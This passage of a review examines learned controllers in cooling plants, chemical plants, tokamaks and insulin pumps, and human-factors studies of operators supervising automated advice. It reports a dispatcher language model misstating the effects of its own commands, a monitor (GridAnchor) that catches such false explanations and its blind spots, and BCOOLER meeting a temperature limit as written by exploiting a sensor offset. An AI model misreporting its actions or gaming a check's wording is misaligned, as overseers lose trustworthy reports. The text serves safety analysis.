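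Only three of the 257 errors introduced into forecasts or voltage estimates led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatcher's own messages. The dispatcher also made mistakes that nobody had introduced, in about 0.4 per cent of steps, usually by misstating how much renewable power its command would cut. An optimiser that checks only the command would miss such a false explanation, but GridAnchor flagged all 18. The dispatcher was a language model with only 0.83 million parameters, so a commercial model might make different mistakes.

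GridAnchor treats the measurements as correct and flags agents that contradict them, so it would have little to detect if false measurements matched the agents' messages. Xia's independent gate allows for some false measurements but checks only the final action. GridAnchor also missed most out-of-date messages that were internally consistent, and it flagged only 27 per cent of the forecasting agent's natural errors in demand, because the demand at one bus barely affects the other measurements. Comparing the forecast with those of five separately trained programs worked better for introduced errors but flagged only 19 per cent of natural ones, because all five were trained on the same data and tended to make the same mistakes.

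## Trials on working equipment

Physical equipment has faults that simulators tend to leave out, such as drifting sensors and sticking valves. Learned controllers have nevertheless run cooling plants, a distillation column and experimental fusion machines without a person approving each action. The strongest evidence for closed-loop control comes from insulin pumps, whose software is simpler. These trials show how engineers move from advice to direct control and what backups they keep, though none put a learned controller in charge of a power grid.

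### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began giving data-centre operators software that recommended cooling settings. According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the operators learned some useful habits from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether the software could save as much energy without them. By 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, with these checks:

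1. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
2. The program discards any action whose effects it cannot predict with confidence.
3. It compares the remaining actions with a list of limits written by the operators, and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
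4. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.
5. If the equipment still breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual transfer to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also leave AI control whenever they like, and conventional rules then take over.

The fourth step protects the data centre from a mistake in the cloud program, but it gives less protection from a bad sensor that misleads both the program and the local check.

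Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12 per cent below its historical level when direct control began, and about 30 per cent below it nine months later. These are the company's own figures. They compare performance with the past, so changes in weather, equipment or computing load could account for part of the saving. The graph also shows a trailing twelve-month average but covers less than a year. If the early points include months before direct control, some of the apparent improvement comes from the averaging.

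It is also unclear whether this counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source, since the controller may only have predicted outcomes and picked the action with the best one. The label matters less to an operator than the checks, which would work the same way for either kind of program.

### Two commercial buildings

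Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a later trial with a much better comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with Trane, which makes building controls, to adapt the Google method to two sites. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

Their program, BCOOLER, could change 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of chillers in use. Ten neural networks predicted energy use and 24 other quantities that had limits, such as the temperature of the cooled water. BCOOLER evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings at a time and kept those that satisfied

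average prediction + spread ≤ limit

where the spread is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose, with invented predictions, that the water must stay below 45°F (about 7°C). If the networks predict 44.6 on average with a spread of 0.2, the total is 44.8 and the action passes. With a spread of 0.7 the total is 45.3, and BCOOLER rejects the action although the average prediction is the same. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding the spread. In 5 per cent of decisions it tried a promising action with less certain effects, in order to learn from it, and the networks retrained every day.

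The plant's past records were difficult to learn from because the existing rules had kept many settings nearly constant. The networks could predict energy use accurately from the weather and the demand for cooling without using the settings, so their predictions were useless for choosing an action. Luo and colleagues found the problem by testing whether the predictions changed in the right direction, for example whether predicted energy use at low demand was higher with two chillers running than with one. They then gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. A grid operator with decades of records could face the same problem, because records of consistent operation contain little information about what other actions would do.

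People also had to write down what the plant must not do. The final list had 59 limits on settings and 24 on their effects. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never needed to list every one in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, which at times left BCOOLER with no permitted action. In other cases the limits forbade actions that were routine under the old rules, and the engineers relaxed those limits.

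The old rules controlled the equipment by default. BCOOLER took over only when a building operator flipped a switch, and control returned to the rules if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Google or Trane could also turn it off. The arrangement resembles Simplex, in which a simple controller backs up a complex one, but it lacks the proof of safety because BCOOLER could break a limit before the rules took over. That is acceptable when water is slightly too warm for a few minutes, but would not be for a turbine close to breaking.

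BCOOLER and the old rules controlled each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed complex. It stayed within the limits about as well as the old rules did.

Trane had tuned the old rules beforehand, so BCOOLER was probably compared with better rules than those in an ordinary building. But engineers helped BCOOLER by fixing its software and adjusting its limits during the trial, and a hand-written rule chose the number of chillers because the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The trials took place between the hot and cold seasons. Savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high, because equipment near full capacity leaves little room for adjustment,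 and this is often when a strained power grid would benefit most from savings.

BCOOLER also found a way around a badly calibrated sensor. The water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, but a chiller's sensor read two degrees higher than the one in the pipe. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F. This saved energy and complied with the limit as written. But if the pipe sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been two degrees too warm, and every check that relied on that sensor would have missed the error.

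### A distillation column and a gas plant

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has tested a learned controller on a more hazardous process, a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional automation had failed because weather changes kept disturbing the column, so operators had to adjust two valves by hand to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible.

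Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the trial moved from advice to control in stages. The controller first learned on a simulator. Engineers then checked it against the plant's data, and operators typed its valve settings into the control system themselves. After that, the controller moved the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) states that the plant kept its interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and its emergency shutdown equipment, and that staff had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned.

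The advisory stage tests whether a recommendation looks sensible to an experienced person, but it does not fully show how the controller will behave alone. Operators enter the settings and can leave out the bad ones, so the controller never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff later said they had become comfortable with it and had learned from some of its methods. The calls still show a weakness in human supervision, because an operator may not be able to tell in time whether an unfamiliar action is an improvement or an error. The switch was also slower to use in practice than in theory if operators felt they needed permission.

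The first announcement reported that the products met their standards but gave no figures for savings. After nearly a year of further operation, Yokogawa (2023) reported that holding the liquid level took 40 per cent less steam with the AI than under manual control. The only sources for this figure are the vendor and its customer, ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant. They compared the AI with earlier manual operation rather than alternating between the two, as the cooling trial did, so differences in weather or production could have affected the result.

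The two accounts also disagree on whether the AI model changed. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the model changed, the 35 days and the following year are records of two different controllers, and it is less certain that one model can cope with changes to the plant. The best independent sign that the controller works is that ENEOS Materials formally adopted it and kept using it, although this is weak evidence of the size of the saving.

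Yokogawa has since used the method at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers there run the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas with amine, a chemical that absorbs them. The company introduced the controllers in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. Yokogawa (2025) reported 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam, about 5 per cent less electricity and far less manual intervention. These too are the vendor's figures, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way. In November 2026 the company began selling a version of its main plant control system with AI functions built in, according to a Japanese-language announcement from Yokogawa (2026). The release makes the method easier to buy but adds no new measurement of its performance.

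### Fusion machines

Cooling plants and distillation columns change slowly, but a learned controller has also been tested at high speed on a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, used a learned controller on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The controller set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

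Conventional control uses many separate feedback loops, which engineers design and tune for each plasma shape. Degrave and colleagues instead specified the shape, position and electric current they wanted, and a neural network learned in simulation how to produce them. On TCV, a conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the network at a set time. The network held several shapes with little error. In one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, which nobody had done on TCV before.

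A compact neural network can make a decision every tenth of a millisecond because all the slow learning takes place beforehand. No person could supervise decisions at that rate. The experiment was still acceptable because losing the plasma on a small research machine only ends the run, and the researchers can start another. In a future power plant, a sudden loss could damage the vessel.

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned controller on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The controller was meant to prevent tearing, a fault in which the magnetic field breaks and reconnects, letting heat escape and sometimes ending the plasma. Higher pressure produces more fusion but makes tearing more likely. One neural network, trained on past experiments, estimated the risk of tearing a short time ahead. Another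 adjusted the heating power and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the estimated risk below a chosen threshold, while conventional controllers carried out its commands.

The plasma under AI control stayed stable, while a plasma that a conventional controller held at a preset pressure developed the instability and collapsed. The comparison shows that the method can work on hardware, but it covered only a few runs of several seconds each, which is too little data for a useful estimate of how often the method fails.

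Later work has focused on accuracy and training time. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) reduced errors in plasma shape by up to 65 per cent in simulation, cut training time to a third or less, and tested the improved controllers on TCV. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on control of SPARC, a tokamak then under construction. That work began in a simulator and has not yet been tried on hardware.

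### A heated loop in place of a reactor

Nuclear fission offers less evidence. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test rig of three connected pipe loops built at Texas A&M University. Four electric heaters with a combined power of 15.7 kilowatts replace the nuclear fuel. A motor moves a dummy control rod, but the rig has no nuclear reaction. It can therefore reproduce flow and heat transfer at low risk, but not the way a reactor's power responds to its temperature.

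The rig combines three kinds of software, and only some of the results come from hardware:

| Part | What Lim and colleagues tested | Did AI control the rig? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulation of the loops | Predictions against measurements at four power levels | No |
| Neural network that predicts temperatures and control settings | Predictions against recorded data that it had not seen | No |
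| GPT-4o as an adviser | Replies to questions about the rig's condition | No |

The neural network used the previous 30 seconds of readings to predict the next 10. Its temperature predictions were typically off by about 1.4 degrees, and its predicted settings for the heaters, pumps and rod by about 4 per cent of their range. However, it was only predicting the settings in recorded data. If it controlled the equipment, its settings would change the next readings, and small errors could build up.

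The error was larger in a more demanding test, in which the network had to predict the settled state of the rig when a user asked for 1.89 kilowatts of electricity. The rig has no generator, so this figure was calculated from the heat. The network predicted 1.10 kilowatts, 42 per cent too low, although its estimate of heating power was only 7 per cent too high. It took 0.57 seconds to cover nearly six minutes of operation, about 600 times faster than real time. At that speed, an operator could compare many plans in advance, but only if the predictions were accurate enough to rank the plans.

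The language model GPT-4o correctly reported that the heaters were cold and the rod fully inserted, and it listed temperature limits to watch. Lim and colleagues write that it gave detailed guidance, including changes in steps of 5 per cent with pauses of 30 seconds, but the sample reply they print only advises moving the rod gradually. The reply also used the predicted state as the target, with no check on whether the prediction was right.

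Other facilities have gone further by using real reactors, though for monitoring. Lim and colleagues cite a digital copy of AGN-201, a small research reactor, which received live data from it. This shows that software can track a reactor, but not that it can control one. Lim and colleagues also describe MARVEL, a microreactor project at Idaho National Laboratory, as designed for tests of autonomous control.

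### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin causes lasting damage, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and an algorithm adjusts an insulin pump. The patient still tells the system about meals and requests a dose for them.

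The announcement is necessary because insulin acts more slowly than food. Food can raise glucose within minutes, while insulin injected under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. A controller that waits for the glucose reading to rise therefore doses too late. If it then gives a large dose, much of the insulin will still be acting after the meal is over, and glucose will fall too far. A dose before the meal avoids this problem.

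In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to two groups. The 112 in the closed-loop group used a pump that predicted glucose about half an hour ahead, raised or lowered the background supply of insulin, and could give extra correction doses. The other 56 had a pump and a glucose sensor but made the adjustments themselves. Patients could turn the automation off, and the pump returned to its preset rate if it lost the sensor signal for long.

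| Group | Time in target range before | Time in target range during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 61% | 71% |
| Pump and sensor without closed loop | 59% | 59% |

The target range was 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood. After adjustment, the difference between the groups in time spent within that range was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by lack of insulin, after a fault in the tubing that delivers it. The algorithm could not compensate by increasing the dose because the insulin was not reaching the body.

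Fully automatic insulin dosing removes the need to announce meals. *Fully Closed-Loop Glucose Control Compared With Insulin Pump Therapy* (Boughton and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 26 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes used each treatment for eight weeks in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 50 per cent of the time with full automation and 36 per cent with a pump and sensor that they managed themselves. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger benefit, also in 26 people, who spent 66 per cent of the time in range with full automation and 32 per cent with usual insulin treatment.

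The 50 per cent is lower than the 71 per cent in the hybrid trial, but these participants began with much worse control, so the difference does not measure the value of announcing meals. Full automation appears most useful for people who often miss mealtime doses. All these algorithms are narrower than the learned controllers in cooling plants or tokamaks. The trials support closed-loop control where a person's life is at stake, but they are not evidence that a more complicated learned program would be as safe.

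### Why a grid cannot have the same trial

Randomised trials work for insulin pumps because there are many patients, one person's pump does not affect another's glucose, and the main outcome changes within weeks. Random assignment spreads age, diet and other differences across the groups, including unmeasured ones. If the algorithm fails, it harms one consenting patient, whom doctors can treat.

The operator of a national grid cannot test a learned controller on half of the grid and use the other half as an unaffected comparison, because the two halves are connected. Individual customers could not opt out either. Alternating controllers by day, as in the cooling trial, would work for measuring frequent outcomes such as fuel costs or minor overloads, if one day's decisions did not affect the next. Engineers could also randomise many separate local feeders, or thousands of home batteries, as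 long as each group was too small to disturb the wider grid.

A trial on a working grid would take too long to show whether a new controller reduces rare blackouts. Suppose a grid has one major blackout every ten years and a new controller would halve the rate. If the old and new controllers ran on alternate days, the trial would have to run for about a thousand years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, and the equipment and software would change many times in that period.

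### Rare failures and the fallback

If the distillation column ran for its 840 hours in early 2022 without a serious failure, that shows with 95 per cent confidence only that such failures happen less often than about once every 12 days. The insulin trial set a tighter limit because 112 people used closed-loop pumps at once. It covered 56 patient-years with no severe low glucose, which by the same calculation means less than one episode in about 19 patient-years. Even the year of operation at Yokkaichi could not rule out a serious failure about every four months.

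These limits apply to the controller and its safeguards together. When interlocks, operators and old control rules are in place as backups, a trial without accidents may mean that the controller never made a dangerous mistake, or that a safeguard corrected each one. The number of corrections is therefore more informative than the number of accidents. Luo and colleagues mention that the safeguards sometimes removed BCOOLER from control but do not say how often, and Yokogawa reports only that its controller needed basically no intervention.

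By counting how often the fallback has to rescue a controller, engineers could estimate a much lower accident rate than they could observe directly. If a controller needs rescuing once a month and the fallback fails in 1 of every 1,000 rescues, an accident would occur about once in 83 years. A trial of a year or two can measure how often the controller needs rescuing. To measure how often the fallback fails, engineers can trigger it deliberately. About 3,000 handovers without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000.

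The multiplication is valid only if the test handovers resemble real emergencies. A fallback that works every time in calm weather may fail in the storm that made the controller fail, and a false sensor reading could both cause the controller's mistake and prevent the fallback from starting. Engineers can test some of these conditions, such as disconnected sensors or extreme loads, but only those they have thought of.

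A fallback can also get worse after the trial ends. At Yokkaichi, stopping the AI meant returning two valves to operators who had adjusted them by hand for years. The plant's management said it wanted automation partly because these experienced operators were retiring. The operators on shift in 2022 still knew how to run the column themselves, so the trial could not test what would happen when successors who had rarely touched the valves had to take over.

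## Experiments with human operators

At Yokkaichi, the fallback was a person who had worked the valves by hand for years. In psychologists' laboratory experiments, people on standby who have mostly watched a machine do the job overlook its failures and recover from them more slowly. Researchers still dispute how far this applies to professional crews in complex control rooms, and few experiments have tested professionals who receive AI advice.

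### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can worsen the problems with its human operator.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. What remains is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill. People who don't use this skill lose it, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when.
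3. It also requires knowledge of the process. People gain this by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily the less they use it.
4. It requires an up-to-date mental picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.
5. Watching does not keep people ready. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour and stay attentive.
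6. Something is probably wrong with the process when the operator has to take over, so the job then demands more skill than usual.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions. An operator who is out of practice corrects too strongly or too late, and the process swings around its target, as a feedback loop does when its gain is too high. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the attempt to fix it.

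An alarm can replace a tired observer, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

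Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to slower work that people once did by hand, such as dispatch or the two valves at Yokkaichi. She had already heard the worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, whose successors would not have them. The argument does not apply to a protective relay, because nobody expects a person to take over its job and so nobody needs to practise it. Bainbridge accepted the same for failures that develop within seconds, which need a reliable automatic response. She thought a plant should not be built if engineers could not provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

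### Complacency and lost awareness

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor imperfect automation. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch those it missed. For some participants the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

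After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using the one whose reliability changed. When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed. The participants could therefore see the failures but had turned their attention to other work. Control-room staff also have other work, and they may wait months rather than minutes for a failure.

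Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also reviewed automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from software or miss a problem because the software did not report it. This bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

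People who have been watching may also not know what is going on when they have to act. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those with less awareness of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought participants had most likely lost awareness because they had moved from working through the information to passively receiving it. Those who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

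### Better routine performance, worse recovery

Researchers call the resulting trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that three of them published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

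| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages combine conflicting results. Five experiments found that awareness fell as automation increased, four found no effect, and two found that it rose. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. The correlations measure how consistent an effect is, not how many extra errors or seconds it causes.

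The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the six, so it needs more support. If it is right, AI advisers are safer when they only show an operator which power lines will overload than when they also recommend a remedy, which counts as choosing the action even though the operator still has the final say.

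Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning object that simple and complex technical systems are fundamentally different, so simple laboratory tasks can't show how a control-room crew will perform. In a nuclear control-room simulation, they had trained professionals run test procedures by hand and with three levels of help from software. They found no loss of performance when a valve failed to close.

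Wickens and colleagues reply that the fault was in a valve, while the software that guided the operators kept working. More help from working software should make a fault easier to handle, so the result is little evidence of what happens when the software fails. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. It tested awareness by having operators identify which readings were important, not state what the readings were. However, the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. The objection about students still stands, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is open for complex workplaces.

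### Airline pilots with a flawed recommendation

A more recent experiment tested professionals with advice that was wrong. Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), asked 32 airline pilots to choose where to land after an emergency in a flight simulator. All had a tablet with a table of nearby airports, and eight pilots used each of four versions:

- The baseline version showed only the table.
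- The recommendation version also listed the best airports once an emergency began.
- The continuous version made no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at each airport, both before and during the emergency.
- The combined version did both.

A hand-tuned scoring formula, rather than machine learning, produced the recommendations, but it used so many criteria that the pilots could not easily see why an airport ranked first.

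In the last of three scenarios, a power cut had closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not account for the other aircraft that would divert there and fill the airport. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information in the table, which did not include traffic.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
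|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the recommendation version and the baseline was statistically significant. The groups were so small that the true risk could be anywhere from slightly lower to 39 times higher. The pilots were under no time pressure, so haste does not explain the result. In the recommendation group, the two pilots who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and started with their own reasoning.

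The advice saved time only in some situations. After an engine failure, pilots with the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with the table alone. The 85-second saving, for recommendations alone, was not quite statistically significant. When a passenger had a heart attack, recommendations alone saved no clear time, because pilots could quickly check the nearest airport themselves and those with a recommendation had to stop and verify it. Pilots with the combined version, many of whom had already prepared a plan, decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though this difference also fell short of statistical significance. In the Hamburg scenario, pilots took about equally long with each version. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the most useful feature was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline version provided.

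### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Several experiments used a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. An AI adviser identified the fault and recommended a procedure, in some cases with an exact setting for a valve or pump. The participants were mostly chemical engineering students. In one comparison of 48 people, those with the adviser reacted and recovered faster in the two simpler scenarios, but not in the hardest one. They rated their overall workload about the same as those without the adviser did, but felt less frustrated.

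The evidence on awareness is contradictory. In that comparison, people with the adviser did worse on questions about the plant's state asked during the scenarios, but a questionnaire afterwards showed no difference. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed 47 participants and reported that awareness had increased. Questions during the task are probably the better test, because people may feel well informed when a screen shows them what to do and still be unable to say what the plant will do next.

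Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe what 92 people did with different kinds of support. Many of those with the AI adviser preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a full procedure, when they also had the least time to check its suggestions. Several did not immediately notice the suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps. When the AI and the procedures seemed to conflict, people stopped using the AI. These participants often relied on the adviser too little, whereas the pilots relied on theirs too much.

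### A time budget for approval

An operator's approval is a real check only if there is time to understand the recommendation, test it and do something else if it is wrong. The time available for this is

time for checking = time until the equipment trips − (age of the data + time to notice + time to recommend + time to act)

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a grid dispatcher who monitors the network at five-minute intervals. An AI recommends a remedy and gives its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the remedy, ask for an explanation, or look for another, for instance by simulating one.

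Suppose a line is overloaded and will disconnect in 15 minutes, as in the simulated French grid. In the worst case, the data are 5 minutes old when the alarm appears. The dispatcher takes 1 minute to notice it, the software takes half a minute to recommend a switching action, and carrying it out takes 2 minutes. That leaves 6.5 minutes to check the recommendation. If reading it takes 1 minute and an independent simulation takes 3, the dispatcher has 2.5 minutes to spare.

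But if the simulation shows that the recommendation is wrong, the dispatcher needs another half minute to get a new one and 4 minutes to check it. That brings the total to 8.5 minutes, 2 more than the dispatcher has. The dispatcher must then choose between the wrong action, an unchecked one and losing the line.

| Situation | Minutes until the line trips | Minutes left for checking | What the dispatcher can do |
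|---|---|---|---|
| Overload forecast for two hours ahead | 120 | 111.5 | Check, refuse and check several alternatives |
| One overload now | 15 | 6.5 | Check once, but not an alternative |
| Three overloads now | 15 | About 2 for each | Read each recommendation |
| One severe overload now | 10 | 1.5 | Read the recommendation |

These figures are invented, except for the 15-minute limit and the five-minute data, but the pattern does not depend on them. In the last two rows, approval is a formality. The dispatcher might spot an absurd recommendation but not a plausible error like the Hanover one. The budget also assumes that the dispatcher already knows the state of the grid. By Bainbridge's figure, a dispatcher who first had to build a mental picture of it would need 15 to 30 minutes, and the line would be lost by then.

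The simplest way to give operators more time is to start earlier. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers operators several plans for preventing overloads up to 24 hours in advance. Operators can also study a class of actions beforehand and let software carry them out under agreed conditions, much as an engineer chooses a relay's settings before a fault occurs.

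Operators need enough time to check a recommendation properly, but the pilots in the Hamburg scenario showed that enough time does not guarantee a real check. Approval records are not sufficient evidence of checking either, because an operator who approves 99 per cent of recommendations may have excellent software or may have stopped checking. A control room could test whether operators are checking by planting wrong recommendations in simulator sessions. If operators caught all of 30 planted errors, the control room could be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least about 90 per cent of errors of that kind.

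### Remedies

**Practice without automation.** Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She cited no trial of regular manual control. Practice should help with the second and third steps of her argument, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that it will not stop people from overlooking errors or accepting bad advice. A dispatcher skilled at manual scheduling may still approve a wrong schedule without studying it.

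A confidence level could help operators decide which advice to check when time is short. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* lists uncertainty estimates among the things grid tools still need for people to trust them appropriately. However, a confidence level helps only if it is low when the advice is wrong. A program with no information about traffic could have been very confident about Hanover. Warnings can also mislead. Berlin was a better choice than Hanover, but the pilots' software marked its slightly wet runways in red. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways acceptable.

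In adaptive task allocation, the software takes over tasks when the operator is busy and hands them back when the operator has time. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues) presents this as a way to keep the benefits of automation with fewer of its drawbacks. Early experiments that Bainbridge reviewed give it some support. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another, the computer began making decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was steering by hand, or when three were waiting if the autopilot was on.

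These handovers carry their own risks because people take time to switch from watching to controlling and have to know which tasks the computer has taken. In one older study, people let the computer do most of the assigning when work was light but overrode it much more often when work was heavy, the opposite of what a designer would want. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's results suggest that changes in the automation's reliability help people stay alert, but Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it.

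Some pilots suggested that the software show its recommendation only after they had made a decision. One compared this to a good captain, who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving his own. The two pilots in the recommendation group who noticed the traffic problem had chosen to work in this order, so they may simply have been more careful than the others. The method takes time, so it suits the first row of the time budget much better than the last.

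### People without help also fail

Operators without AI are an imperfect standard for comparison because they also make mistakes. In the chemical-plant experiments, some people with paper procedures and unsorted alarms used the wrong procedure and turned to the right one only after the first had failed. One participant who wanted to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button, which was the same colour as the close button. Abbas and colleagues also cite a test with 32 graduate students in which a decision aid for nuclear operators reduced both errors and decision time by 25 per cent.

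A rough calculation shows how accurate advice must be to help. Suppose people without an aid choose badly in 1 of every 8 cases, and people with one follow 6 of every 8 wrong recommendations but never choose badly when the recommendation is right. The aid then reduces bad choices as long as fewer than 1 in 6 recommendations are wrong. If 1 in 100 is wrong, people with the aid choose badly in 0.75 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent without it. The assumed rates of 1 in 8 and 6 in 8 come from the Hamburg scenario, which the researchers designed to mislead, so the result is only illustrative. But it explains why an aid can be worth having even if people follow most of its wrong recommendations.

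The calculation counts all bad choices equally. Operators working without software tend to make different mistakes at different times, whereas one flawed program can give the same wrong advice to every control room that uses it, perhaps during the same storm. This is another case of common-cause failure, and on a connected grid ten errors can do far more damage if they happen at the same time.

If Bainbridge is right that operators lose skills they don't practise, those who have used an adviser for ten years will do worse without it than the unaided operators in today's experiments. A company could measure the decline by having its staff work some simulator shifts each year with the adviser switched off and comparing their error rates with those from before it installed the adviser.

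## Observation of devices and programs acting together

Devices coordinate when their separate actions add up to a result that none of them could produce alone, and they can do this without exchanging messages. Glavic (2006), in *Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describes two devices at neighbouring points on a grid. Each disconnects some customers when its own voltage has been too low for too long. The device with the lower voltage acts first, which raises the voltage at both points, so the second device may not have to disconnect anyone.

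### Four kinds of coordination

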